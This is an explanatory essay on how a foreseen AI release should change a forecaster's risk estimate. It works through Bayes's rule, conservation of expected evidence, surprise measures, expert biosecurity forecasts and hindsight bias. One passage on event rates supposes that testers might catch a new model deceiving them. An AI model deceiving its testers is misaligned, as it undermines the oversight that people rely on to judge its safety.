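# Whether a Foreseen AI Release Should Change a Forecaster's Risk Estimate

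## The question, and the rule of probability behind it

A risk estimate is the probability a person assigns to a specific bad outcome, either by a given date or ever. In arguments about artificial intelligence, the outcome is usually an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, in which systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend cause human extinction or something comparably permanent. People often revise these estimates just after a capability release, when a company publishes or announces a system that can do things earlier systems could not. Whether the release should change the estimate depends largely on what the person expected beforehand. Probability theory has a rule for this that takes only a few lines to derive, and people misapply it in both directions.

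The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the problem in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He described a familiar pattern in which people try a new model, find it better than the last one, and are impressed. Many who had not worried about existential risk from misaligned AI then become much more worried.

Some people have good reason to raise their risk estimate when a new model is released. They may not have expected AI to improve so much so soon, or they may have met other unexpected evidence at about the same time, such as experts signing public letters or quitting their jobs. A sharp rise is suspect in people who did expect the improvement, because they could have included the coming model in their estimate before it arrived. They probably either failed to include it or are now overreacting. By Carlsmith's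 test, someone who reasons well about probability and now thinks catastrophe unlikely should probably not be able to predict that the next model will make them far more worried.

A single rise after a single release does not prove that a forecaster made a mistake, since new evidence can raise or lower an estimate. Probability theory rules out expecting a rise with no possible fall to balance it. Carlsmith says he has seen this pattern in himself. One reader, commenting on *Predictable updating about AI risk*, suggested that it comes naturally because many people treat a danger's probability as roughly zero until a formal argument or a real mishap convinces them otherwise. The reader added that this habit lets them get on with other work but can also lead them to neglect very large risks.

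### Risk estimates and Bayes's rule

In a 2021 report, for example, Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. The outcome and the date are both part of the estimate, and 5% by 2030 would be a different and much more alarming claim. The figure expresses a degree of confidence. Someone with that confidence should consider $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Nobody could collect on human extinction, so here the ticket only defines what the number means. One can also read the figure as a claim about a track record, because about one in twenty of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5% happen.

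A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true, supposing that another is. The usual notation is P(H | E), where H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability of catastrophe by 2070, supposing that next year's best model passes some stated test. This estimate can be much higher or lower than the forecaster's overall estimate, and the forecaster can make it before anyone knows whether the model will pass.

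Bayes's rule connects the conditional probability to the evidence. Suppose a woman walking home wonders whether her neighbour is in. He was in on forty of the past hundred evenings, and she knows how often his front window was lit.

| | Light in the window | No light | All evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour in | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Neighbour out | 9 | 51 | 60 |
| All evenings | 45 | 55 | 100 |

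Before she turns the corner, her probability that he is in is 40%. If she then sees a light, only the 45 evenings with a light matter, and he was in on 36 of them, so her probability rises to 80%. If the window is dark, he was in on 4 evenings out of 55, and she drops to about 7%. In symbols, the same division is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

which for the light gives 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.45 = 0.8. Statisticians call P(H) the prior probability and P(H | E) the posterior. The difference between them is the update.

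The strength of evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A light is 90% probable when the neighbour is in and 15% probable when he is out, so the ratio is six. Her odds that he is in start at 2 to 3, and multiplying by six makes them 12 to 3, which is again 80%. If he lit a lamp equally often whether he was in or out, the ratio would be one and seeing the light would not change her odds, even if lights in that window were very rare. Surprise, meaning how improbable an event was by a person's own earlier probabilities, is therefore different from the strength of the evidence about H. A new AI model can surprise a forecaster without changing the risk estimate, if the forecaster thinks such a model is just as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

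### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the woman turns the corner, she knows that her estimate has a 45% chance of rising to 80% and a 55% chance of falling to about 7%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 36% plus 4%, or 40%, which is her current estimate.

The agreement does not depend on the numbers in the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave the general rule the name it now has among writers on AI risk, with a derivation of three lines. If H is true, then it is true either together with E or without it:

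P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one of them times the conditional probability of the other, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

On the left stands the present probability. On the right stands the average of the two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. If the evidence can come out in more than two ways, the sum has more terms and the argument stays the same. A little rearrangement turns it into a statement about changes:

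[P(H | E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H | not-E)] × P(not-E)

The possible rise times its probability equals the possible fall times its probability. In the lit window example, a 40-point rise times 0.45 and a 32.7-point fall times 0.55 both equal about 18 points.

Yudkowsky also put the rule in words: "for every expectation of evidence, there is an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence". "Equal" refers to the product of the evidence's size and its probability. As he explains, a high chance of weak evidence in one direction balances a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

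The mathematics was already known in 2007. Statisticians call the result the law of total expectation, or of iterated expectations: the average of the conditional averages is the overall average. Let X be 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The average of X is then P(H), its conditional averages are P(H | E) and P(H | not-E), and the law becomes the equation above. It applies to anyone whose probabilities are consistent and who revises them by Bayes's rule, provided that the proposition stays the same between estimates and the changes come from learning. A man who knows that he will have forgotten his password by next week has no reason to doubt it today, because that change will come from forgetting.

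Yudkowsky's illustration comes from the German witch trials. Friedrich Spee was a Jesuit priest who, in Yudkowsky's account, heard the confessions of condemned witches. His attack on the trials, *Cautio Criminalis*, appeared in 1631, anonymously according to GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history. Spee described how the accusers reasoned. They took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life too, because witches take care to seem virtuous. Fear in prison showed guilt, and so did calm, because witches put on a bold front. If she ran away on hearing of the charge, she was guilty, and if she stayed, the devil had held her back. University of Virginia Press, which publishes Marcus Hellyer's English translation, says Spee showed that an innocent person had no way to prove her innocence.

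The accusers are wrong to count both a good life and a bad life as evidence of a woman's guilt, whatever probability a judge starts with. Suppose he is 30% sure she is guilty before he asks how she has lived. A report of a bad life would raise that to 50%, and a report of a good life to 40%. Either way, he ends at 40% or above, so the average of his later probabilities cannot be 30%. If he started at 45% instead, a report of a good life would lower his probability to 40%, which makes it evidence in her favour.

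A spectator at any one trial would have heard only one branch of this reasoning, which might have sounded sensible, but Spee had heard them all. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment. He applies the same test to the wartime claim that an absence of sabotage was evidence of a Japanese-American fifth column. Anyone who believed that also had to believe that sabotage would have been evidence against a fifth column.

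Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018, more or less, that experiments could increase his concern but only arguments from first principles could reduce it. The speaker was not choosing his words carefully, but taken literally, they mean that no experiment could reassure him, in which case none should alarm him either. A sceptic makes the same mistake in the other direction by counting every harmless release as reassurance and dismissing every troubling one as marketing.

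### Two misreadings

An event that a forecaster foresaw can still change their estimate, because beforehand they could only account for the probability that it would happen. People who have just met the rule often conclude otherwise. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives an example from the French presidential election of 2022. In January of that year, a forecaster gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Because the considerations so far favour Macron, the next one probably will too. If it does, the forecaster might go up to 63%, and if it goes against him, down to 54%. These figures imply a two-in-three chance of favourable news, since the expected rise (two thirds of 3 points) must equal the expected fall (one third of 6). The forecaster expected the favourable news but still updates when it comes, because until then the unfavourable news was also possible.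 As Lewis says in a note, one should keep updating on expected evidence so long as one was not certain of it.

A foreseen event should leave a forecaster's estimate unchanged only if the forecaster was already certain it would happen or its likelihood ratio was one. Otherwise the estimate should change, by an amount that depends on how probable the event was and on the conditional estimates the forecaster held beforehand.

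A person can sometimes predict which way their estimate will move. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Abram Demski, 2019) puts the opposite view first on its list of errors: that nobody should be able to guess the direction, because anyone who could would have moved already. That view is correct when a person starts at 50% and the evidence is equally likely to point either way, but it is false in general. In Carlsmith's counterexample, someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. That person should be 99% sure of becoming more confident by one percentage point, and should expect a 1% chance of falling to zero. The average of the two outcomes is 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%, which matches the current estimate, so the person has no reason to change the estimate before reading the newspaper.

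Demski gives the example of a person who already mostly believes a universal law. She can confidently expect each day to pass without a counterexample, and each day that does makes her slightly surer of the law. A counterexample would immediately make her disbelieve it completely.

Lewis finds this misreading even in a Facebook post by Yudkowsky, which describes sane people's beliefs as wandering at random and everyone else's as drifting in predictable directions. Nothing in the 2007 post supports that description. The rule fixes only the average of the later probabilities, so it allows any pattern of rises and falls with the right average.

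### Two intuitions about a foreseen release

A forecaster who saw a model coming may naturally think that its release changes nothing, because it was predictable. Scott Alexander (2024) gives a strong version of this argument in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, though his examples are terrorism, pandemics and scandals. He argues that before the September 11 attacks, analysts could have fitted a distribution to the record of past attacks, concluded that an enormous one would come every fifty years or so, and paid for the matching level of protection. When the attack came, they should have noted that it fit their estimate and carried on as before.

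In Alexander's worked example, the estimate does change. Someone is undecided between two theories, one that laboratory leaks have a 33% chance of causing a pandemic each decade and one that the chance is 10%. With even odds on the two, the overall chance is about 21% per decade. If an investigation then shows that COVID came from a laboratory, the probability of the high-risk theory rises to 76% and the chance of another such pandemic in the next decade rises to 27.5%. If COVID did not come from a laboratory, the chance falls to 20%. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% as well. That is a reasonable point about policy, and it holds as long as no important threshold lies between the two numbers. But "nothing has changed" is not true of the estimate itself, which rises by about six points if COVID came from a laboratory.

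The argument is also strongest when the record is long. One more mass shooting, after more than a hundred others, changes an estimate very little. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such record, so a single observation can matter more. Alexander himself makes exceptions for events that reveal a deeper flaw in a person's model, and for events so improbable under the old view that one instance calls for a large change.

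The opposing thought is "now that I see it, I must think again", and Carlsmith describes having it himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, so using the models of early 2023 gave him little reason to change his explicit beliefs, yet his gut feeling shifted towards alarm. That April he opened a paper in which 25 artificial agents, placed in a setting like the computer game *The Sims*, organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. He counts this shift as an avoidable mistake, because a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing such a thing one day.

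He thinks the feeling may still be informative, because his later self will have more data and some things are easier to judge from close up. He would trust a soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means, even though a journalist may have the accurate count. If he can tell now that a future system will frighten him, and he trusts the judgment he will make then, he should already be more worried.

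Alexander and Carlsmith agree on this more than their slogans suggest. Alexander wants protection against terrorists to be funded before an attack, and Carlsmith wants people to worry about AI before a frightening model arrives. They disagree about what someone who failed to do this should do once the model is here. Alexander advises checking the earlier calculation and, if it stands, carrying on as before. Carlsmith had more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after publishing it, and was not sure that he had received enough new evidence to justify the change. He thought it better to admit that the first number had been wrong.

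## Before the release: setting what each outcome would do to the estimate

Carlsmith realised only after publishing his 5% that he did not believe it. A forecaster can often catch this kind of error before a release by splitting the risk estimate into parts and checking that they fit together. The forecaster first names an outcome to watch for, such as the next model passing a stated test by a stated date, and gives it a probability, *p*. Then come two conditional estimates: *a*, the probability of catastrophe if the outcome happens, and *b*, the probability of catastrophe if it does not. The average of *a* and *b*, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, has to equal the present estimate, *r*:

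r = p·a + (1 − p)·b

This is the equation for conservation of expected evidence, with single letters replacing the longer symbols. If the two sides are not equal, at least one of the four numbers does not match what the forecaster believes.

In Carlsmith's example, written when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their present estimate must therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. Futures in which GPT-6 is scary smart account for 40 of those 42 percentage points.

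Carlsmith lets readers decide what "scary smart" means. That is good enough for an illustration, but on a real record it would let the forecaster decide after the release whether the new model counted. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post from October 2023 inspired by Carlsmith's essay, attempts the exercise in public. For each item, the writer notes what is uncertain, what to expect and how strongly, and what to conclude if the expectation fails. In one entry, the writer gives about a 70% chance of "major moves" on AI by the US government before the end of 2024, and admits that the phrase is vague. Most of the updates are "slight", "small" or "medium" instead of numbers, so nobody can check whether they balance. The writer also worries that declaring in advance that an event means little could make it harder to change course if unforeseen circumstances make the event important.

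### When the parts do not add up

Carlsmith describes two ways of getting the sum wrong. In one, a person answers 10% from gut feeling, without dividing the future into cases. If this person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be scary smart and would raise the estimate to 50% on seeing it, 10% is too low, because those futures alone contribute 40 percentage points.

In the other, the person does divide the future into cases, but GPT-6 is too far away to provoke a gut reaction. They guess 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it is not, for a total of 18%. These numbers pass the check, but the 20% is wrong because the person will be at 50% when such a model arrives. Checking the arithmetic can reveal inconsistent numbers, but not whether the person has honestly forecast their own reaction.

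Carlsmith uses a bet to show what the mistake would cost, assuming somebody could collect on it. The person agrees to sell a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens. The price is $30, and the sale goes through only if GPT-6 is scary smart. At a risk estimate of 20%, the ticket is worth $20, so the sale looks like a $10 gain. If GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, the person will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30.

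His own 5% had the same fault. In the same report he had given a 65% probability that AI systems advanced and agentic enough to pose the danger would be developed by 2070. If catastrophe from AI is close to impossible without such systems, *b* is about zero and *a* must be 5/65, or about 8%. Carlsmith had in effect predicted that, when he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that. Anyone who has an overall figure but has never written down the conditional ones can solve the equation for *a* in this way and check whether the result is believable.

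Psychologists have found a similar gap in estimates about elections. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked sixty Princeton undergraduates about pairs of swing states in the 1992 American presidential election. One group learned whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the chance of the same result in the other. A second group only supposed the first result, and a control group heard nothing about it. The average estimate was 51% in the control group, 53% in the group that supposed and 64% in the group that learned. Supposing the result had almost no effect, even though it was relevant to the second state. The estimates of those who learned the result were closer to what had happened.

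The researchers suggest that people who suppose a thing may be unable to imagine believing it. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) likewise found that their subjects treated hypothetical signals as less informative. If forecasters of catastrophe are like these subjects, the *a* and *b* they write in advance will tend to be too close together. But Zhao and colleagues ran two more experiments with decks of cards, and in one of them the people who supposed gave more extreme estimates than the people who learned. In all three experiments, supposing made people less accurate.

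### How far each outcome moves the estimate

The size of the update follows from the same equation. If the outcome happens, the estimate goes from *r* to *a*, so the rise is

a − r = a − p·a − (1 − p)·b = (1 − p)(a − b)

and if the outcome does not happen, the fall is

r − b = p·a + (1 − p)·b − b = p(a − b)

The gap *a* − *b* is how much the outcome matters to the risk. The rise is this gap multiplied by 1 − *p*, the share of the gap the forecaster has not yet allowed for. In the GPT-6 example the gap is 40 points, so a scary smart GPT-6 raises the estimate by 0.2 × 40, or 8 points, from 42% to 50%. A disappointing GPT-6 lowers it by 0.8 × 40, or 32 points, to 10%.

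The table keeps *a* at 50% and *b* at 10% and changes only how strongly the forecaster expects the outcome.

| Probability of the outcome (*p*) | Estimate before the release | Rise if it happens | Fall if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 32 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 30% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 42% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 99% | 49.6% | 0.4 points | 39.6 points |

Four people who held these views would all be at 50% after a scary smart GPT-6. They agree about what such a model would mean, and before the release they disagreed only about whether it was coming. An observer would think the first had changed their mind dramatically and the last hadn't changed theirs at all. The size of an update alone is therefore weak evidence of how worried a person is or how well they reason.

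Forecasters may find the last column harder to accept. A model that passes a test makes news, while a deadline that goes by without such a model is easy to miss. Somebody who gave the outcome 80%, and would have raised their risk estimate 8 points on seeing it, has to lower the estimate 32 points when the date passes without it. Anyone who knows they would not come down that far should move *b* closer to *a*, which also shrinks the rise. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* has an entry of this kind on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Really good agents in 2024 would make the writer a bit more worried, and agents as poor as those of 2023 would be slightly reassuring. The writer explains that the second change is small because the early arrival of agents was never a main reason for the worry.

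The four numbers also determine the likelihood ratio, which gives the forecaster another way to check them. By Bayes's rule, the person in Carlsmith's example must think that GPT-6 will be scary smart with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.42, or 95%, if catastrophe is coming, and with probability 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.58, or 69%, if it is not. The ratio is about 1.4. A forecaster might well find one of these figures implausible. Someone who thinks a scary smart GPT-6 is equally likely whether or not catastrophe is coming should have a ratio of one, and cannot also hold that *a* is 50% and *b* is 10%.

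### The limit on a rise

Since *b* cannot be negative, *r* is at least *p*·*a*. Dividing by *p* and *r* gives

a / r ≤ 1 / p

An event that the forecaster expected with probability *p* can multiply the risk estimate by at most 1/*p*. If the forecaster gave the event 80%, it can raise the estimate by at most a quarter, such as from 10% to 12.5%. The person who said 10% from the gut and went to 50% on seeing GPT-6 ended up at four times that limit. Such a fivefold increase is possible only if the event had a probability of 20% or less.

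The estimate reaches the limit exactly when *b* is zero, meaning catastrophe cannot happen without the event. The gap between *a* and *b* also cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so an event expected at 80% can never raise the estimate by more than 20 percentage points, whatever the forecaster believes about AI.

These limits matter most for people whose estimates are very low. Carlsmith takes a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. (Thorstad has since called that too generous, and doubts that estimating the risk makes good methodological sense.) Carlsmith imagines someone with this estimate who sees an impressive GPT-6 and begins to feel that 1% is about right. If the model's quality is the only reason for this 50,000-fold rise, the person must have given a model that good a probability of one in 50,000 or less. A sceptic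 who had seen the trend and thought such a model more likely than not could not consistently go above 0.00004%.

The outcome can also be a publication rather than a model release. Carlsmith considers a sceptic who stays below 0.1% because the argument for catastrophe has not been peer reviewed. If this person thinks there is a 10% chance that a paper on it will appear in *Nature* within some years, and would then go above 1%, their present estimate should already be above 0.1%. Similar arithmetic limits the chance that they will ever reach a higher estimate, for whatever reason.

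*a* is itself an average. A release brings many details, and the forecaster may end up well above or below *a* once they are in. Carlsmith's example is a person whose estimate of catastrophe averages 10%, supposing GPT-6 is scary smart. This person might expect a 5% chance of jumping to 99% on seeing such a model and a 5% chance of dropping to about zero. The remaining cases must then average 5.6% to keep the overall average at 10%. So a forecaster who lands far from *a* has not necessarily broken any rule, but something improbable, other than the named outcome, must account for the difference.

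### Improbable events and informative ones

The estimate can rise a lot only if the forecaster gave the event a low probability. A low probability is not enough, because if *a* and *b* are equal the formula gives an update of zero for any *p*. One entry in the 2023 forum post comes close to this case. The writer gives about 65% to significant AI-assisted interference in the 2024 American elections, and mostly does not want to change any belief about existential risk whether or not it happens. The tools already existed, and so did people with the means and the will to use them. The writer argues that whether somebody went through with it would be little evidence about AI development, unless it led to a change in policy.

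Writers on information theory and psychology have separate measures for two things that people mix together when they call a release surprising. The older measure, called Shannon surprise or surprisal, is the negative logarithm of the event's probability, −log *p*, and its unit is the bit when the logarithm is base 2. An event at 50% carries one bit of surprise, an event at 80% about a third of a bit, and an event at 1% about 6.6 bits. According to *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022), the only belief that affects this measure is the probability the person gave to the event.

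Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed the other measure, Bayesian surprise. *Novelty or Surprise?* describes it as the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation. It is the average, across hypotheses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, weighted by the new probabilities. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Itti and Baldi named their unit the "wow", which for a single hypothesis is a doubling of its probability.

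*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* recounts Itti and Baldi's use of television static to show the difference between Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise. Any particular pattern of random dots is extremely improbable, so each new frame has high Shannon surprise. But a viewer who already knows that the set is showing static learns nothing from the next frame about what is on, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

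In the GPT-6 example, the only hypotheses are catastrophe and no catastrophe. A scary smart GPT-6 carries 0.32 bits of Shannon surprise. It raises the probability of catastrophe from 42% to 50%, which is 0.02 bits of Bayesian surprise. A disappointing GPT-6 carries 2.3 bits of Shannon surprise and 0.36 bits of Bayesian surprise. If a model suddenly writes excellent poetry, an outcome to which the forecaster had given 1%, that carries 6.6 bits of Shannon surprise. But if poetry has no bearing on the risk, it carries no Bayesian surprise about catastrophe.

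The qualifier "as regards catastrophe" matters because Bayesian surprise depends on which hypotheses the observer is weighing. The poetry might change the forecaster's mind about how fast AI is improving, or about the future of publishing.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) criticizes both measures. Shannon surprise does not separate how improbable an event was from how much knowledge it brings. Under Bayesian surprise, beliefs harden as observations accumulate, so later events count as less and less surprising. For a forecaster this hardening is often correct, and how far it should have gone depends on the length of the record.

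### One draw from an unknown rate

Many outcomes that a forecaster might watch for can happen more than once. For example, testers might catch a new model deceiving them, or a criminal might use it in a damaging attack. The risk often depends on the underlying rate of such events, and a single event is one piece of evidence about that rate. Scott Alexander's calculation about laboratory leaks has this form, and the working shows why his update is modest.

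He gives even odds to two theories, one putting the chance of a leak at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. The average is 21.5%, which he reports as 21%. A leak is 3.3 times as likely under the high-risk theory, so one leak would shift the odds to 33 to 10 in its favor, and reweighting the two rates gives his 27.5%. A decade without a leak has a probability of 67% under the high-risk theory and 90% under the other, so it would shift the odds to 67 to 90 and lower the average to about 20%.

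In such cases, when an event happens, the estimate for the next period rises by the variance of the rate divided by its mean. The variance is the average squared distance of the possible rates from their mean. Each of Alexander's rates lies 11.5 points from the mean, so the variance is 0.115², or 0.0132, and dividing by the mean of 0.215 gives a rise of about 6 points. If the event does not happen, the estimate falls by the variance divided by 1 − 0.215, which is less than 2 points.

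The mean of the rate is the forecaster's *p*, and the variance measures how unsure the forecaster is about the rate. Someone certain that the rate is 21.5% has a variance of zero and should not change their estimate after a leak, even though the leak had only about one chance in five. A long record has nearly the same effect. By Laplace's rule of succession, a forecaster who began by thinking every rate equally likely, and has since seen 20 leaks in 100 decades, would estimate the chance of a leak in the next decade at 21/102, or 20.6%. A leak in that decade would raise the estimate to 22/103, or 21.4%. The event is about as improbable as in Alexander's example, but the estimate rises by less than one percentage point, compared with about six in his.

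Alexander lists exceptions to his advice against learning from dramatic events, and most of them fit the formulas. He grants that people must respond to an event even when it changes no forecast, for example by sending aid after a hurricane in New Orleans. He also grants that a model from 2000 needs the data that have come in since, and that a dramatic event may remind people to add them. In that case the update comes from all the data added rather than from the latest event.

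His other exceptions are cases where a single event should move the estimate a long way. An enormous terrorist attack might turn out to be the work of the Illuminati, who had until recently confined themselves to manipulating financial markets. The attack itself may have been within expectations, but its perpetrators were not, and it is their change of method that raises the forecast. If King Charles proved to be a lizardman, everyone should think it more probable that Joe Biden is one too, because the event had a tiny *p* and would be very informative. Alexander's last case is a spouse who cheats at the first opportunity. He says that this is not really a matter of distributions but of learning how the world works. One can also describe it as a rate about which the other spouse had almost no record, so that the variance was large. (He thinks the deepest objection to his view is that dramatic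 events help people to coordinate, which is a separate matter from what they teach.)

Forecasters of AI catastrophe are more like the spouse than the person with a hundred decades of data. They have only a few generations of capable models to learn from, each different from the last, and they disagree about whether evidence from the early models applies to later ones.

Alexander cautions that the event itself may be in doubt. Someone who thought laboratory leaks very improbable should need strong evidence before accepting that COVID was one, and so should revise their estimate even less on the existing evidence. The same applies to a disputed test result. If the forecaster ends up with probability *q* that the outcome really happened, the new estimate is *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*, provided that the evidence affects the probability of catastrophe only through the outcome. Zhao and colleagues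 credit this kind of revision to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In the GPT-6 example, reports that leave the person 90% sure, up from 80%, raise the risk estimate from 42% to 46%, half the rise that certainty would bring.

### A real set of conditional estimates

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The panel estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under each of thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

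The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% for the year. When the experts supposed that an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%. The test measures skill in troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and it is hard. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The panel was asked to imagine this specific result in the first quarter of 2026, so the outcome was much more definite than "scary smart".

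The second estimate, 1.5%, is five times the first, 0.3%, so the limit on a rise means that a single person who held both could have given the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving by then. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030, which is at least compatible with that limit. Medians from separate questions may come from different people, so this check can show only that the panel's answers were not obviously inconsistent.

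The institute then worked with SecureBio, which helped create the test, to compare existing models with the teams. They found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. By the panel's own figures, its members had reason to raise their estimates a good deal, perhaps to 1.5%.

A later survey by the institute gives some idea of forecasters' estimates after the capability existed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for a project that began in August 2025, four months after the o3 result. The respondents' median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. This survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the figure slightly if anything. The comparison is rough because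 the panels differed and the middle half of the later answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, but the later median does not suggest that forecasters had moved to 1.5%.

The experiment on swing states would lead one to expect the opposite, since here the supposition seems to have had a stronger effect than the fact. Carlsmith mentions several reasons why people react less than they had predicted when an AI milestone arrives. Sometimes the feat is weaker evidence than they thought, as happened with chess. Sometimes they had pictured it happening in a stranger world, and it is less frightening when their surroundings are still ordinary. The experts on the first panel may have imagined that any AI able to match virologists on paper could also guide a novice at the bench. They may also have assumed that nobody would have put safeguards in place. Their estimates were very sensitive to that assumption.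 Supposing that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models, and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, the estimate was 0.4%. A recorded conditional estimate is of little use unless the forecaster also notes what else they assumed.

The survey by Parry and colleagues also allowed a more direct test of the procedure, because the same people answered before and after a result. Active Site, a nonprofit, was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with AI and 12% of the group without it to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and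 6.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The median forecaster had put the chance of an outbreak at 1.3% if half the novices in such a trial succeeded, and at 0.3% if only 5% did. The actual result was far below expectations, so it should have lowered their estimates somewhat. The median did fall, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

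By the formula, the people who best foresaw the trial's result should have changed their estimates less than the others. Parry and colleagues report separately on the 15 respondents who forecast the trial most accurately. Six of them (40%, the same share as in the whole group) lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Fifteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and even accurate forecasters may have found the result lower than they expected. But there is no sign here that the people who foresaw the result had already accounted for it in their estimates.

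## At the release: finding out whether the capability had been forecast

The people who forecast the laboratory trial had written their numbers down, so the researchers could look up who had foreseen the result. Most people who revise their view of AI after a release have no such record. The size of their update still depends on *p*, the probability they gave the outcome beforehand, so they have to reconstruct it on release day. The best source is a dated forecast with a probability, followed by a trend with its error range. The weakest is a memory of having expected the outcome, which people often express as "everyone knew this was coming".

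### Forecasts and trends

A dated forecast supplies *p* directly, as long as the forecaster specified the measurement precisely enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR then revised its set of tasks, and in January 2026 *Time Horizon 1.1* put the same model at 3 hours 34 minutes. If a forecaster had predicted "more than three hours" without naming the set of tasks, the revision would have changed the forecast from wrong to right.

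People who made no forecast can fit a line through the earlier models' results and extend it to the release date. They also need a range around the line, such as one wide enough to contain nine in ten results. A model that lands inside the range should not surprise anyone who trusted the trend. If it lands outside, dividing its distance from the line by the slope shows how many months early or late it came.

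Someone who draws the trend line after the release can choose where it starts and where it bends, and those choices can make the same model look like a leap or a routine step. A trend also shows only what a person could have forecast. For example, a sceptic who expected progress to flatten in 2025 did not foresee a model that continued the trend.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the classic evidence comes from three experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975 (reprinted as Fischhoff, 2003).

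In the first experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes from the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so most of the students in them believed something false.

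Among the English-speaking students, those who had read no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had read no outcome. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times using four different events, which allowed 24 comparisons of this kind. In all 24, people who had read of an outcome thought it more probable than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

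The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who thought the British had won rated this fact as highly relevant, while readers who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it much less relevant.

People can reasonably give a higher probability after an event than before it. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, drawing a third blue ball should raise the estimated chance that a later draw will be blue from 50% to 57%, by Laplace's rule of succession. Fischhoff's students might likewise have learned something about colonial wars from the ending, and they would be mistaken only if they thought they had known it all along.

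Fischhoff tested this in his second experiment, where 80 students knew an ending but had to answer as they would have done without knowing it. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who did not know the ending, and the difference between 9.2 and 10.8 was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students had answered. Those who knew an ending gave it 8.7 points more than those who did not, even though they had been told that the other students did not know it. This result applies directly to the claim that "everyone knew", because the person making it has already seen the outcome and is judging what other people believed beforehand.

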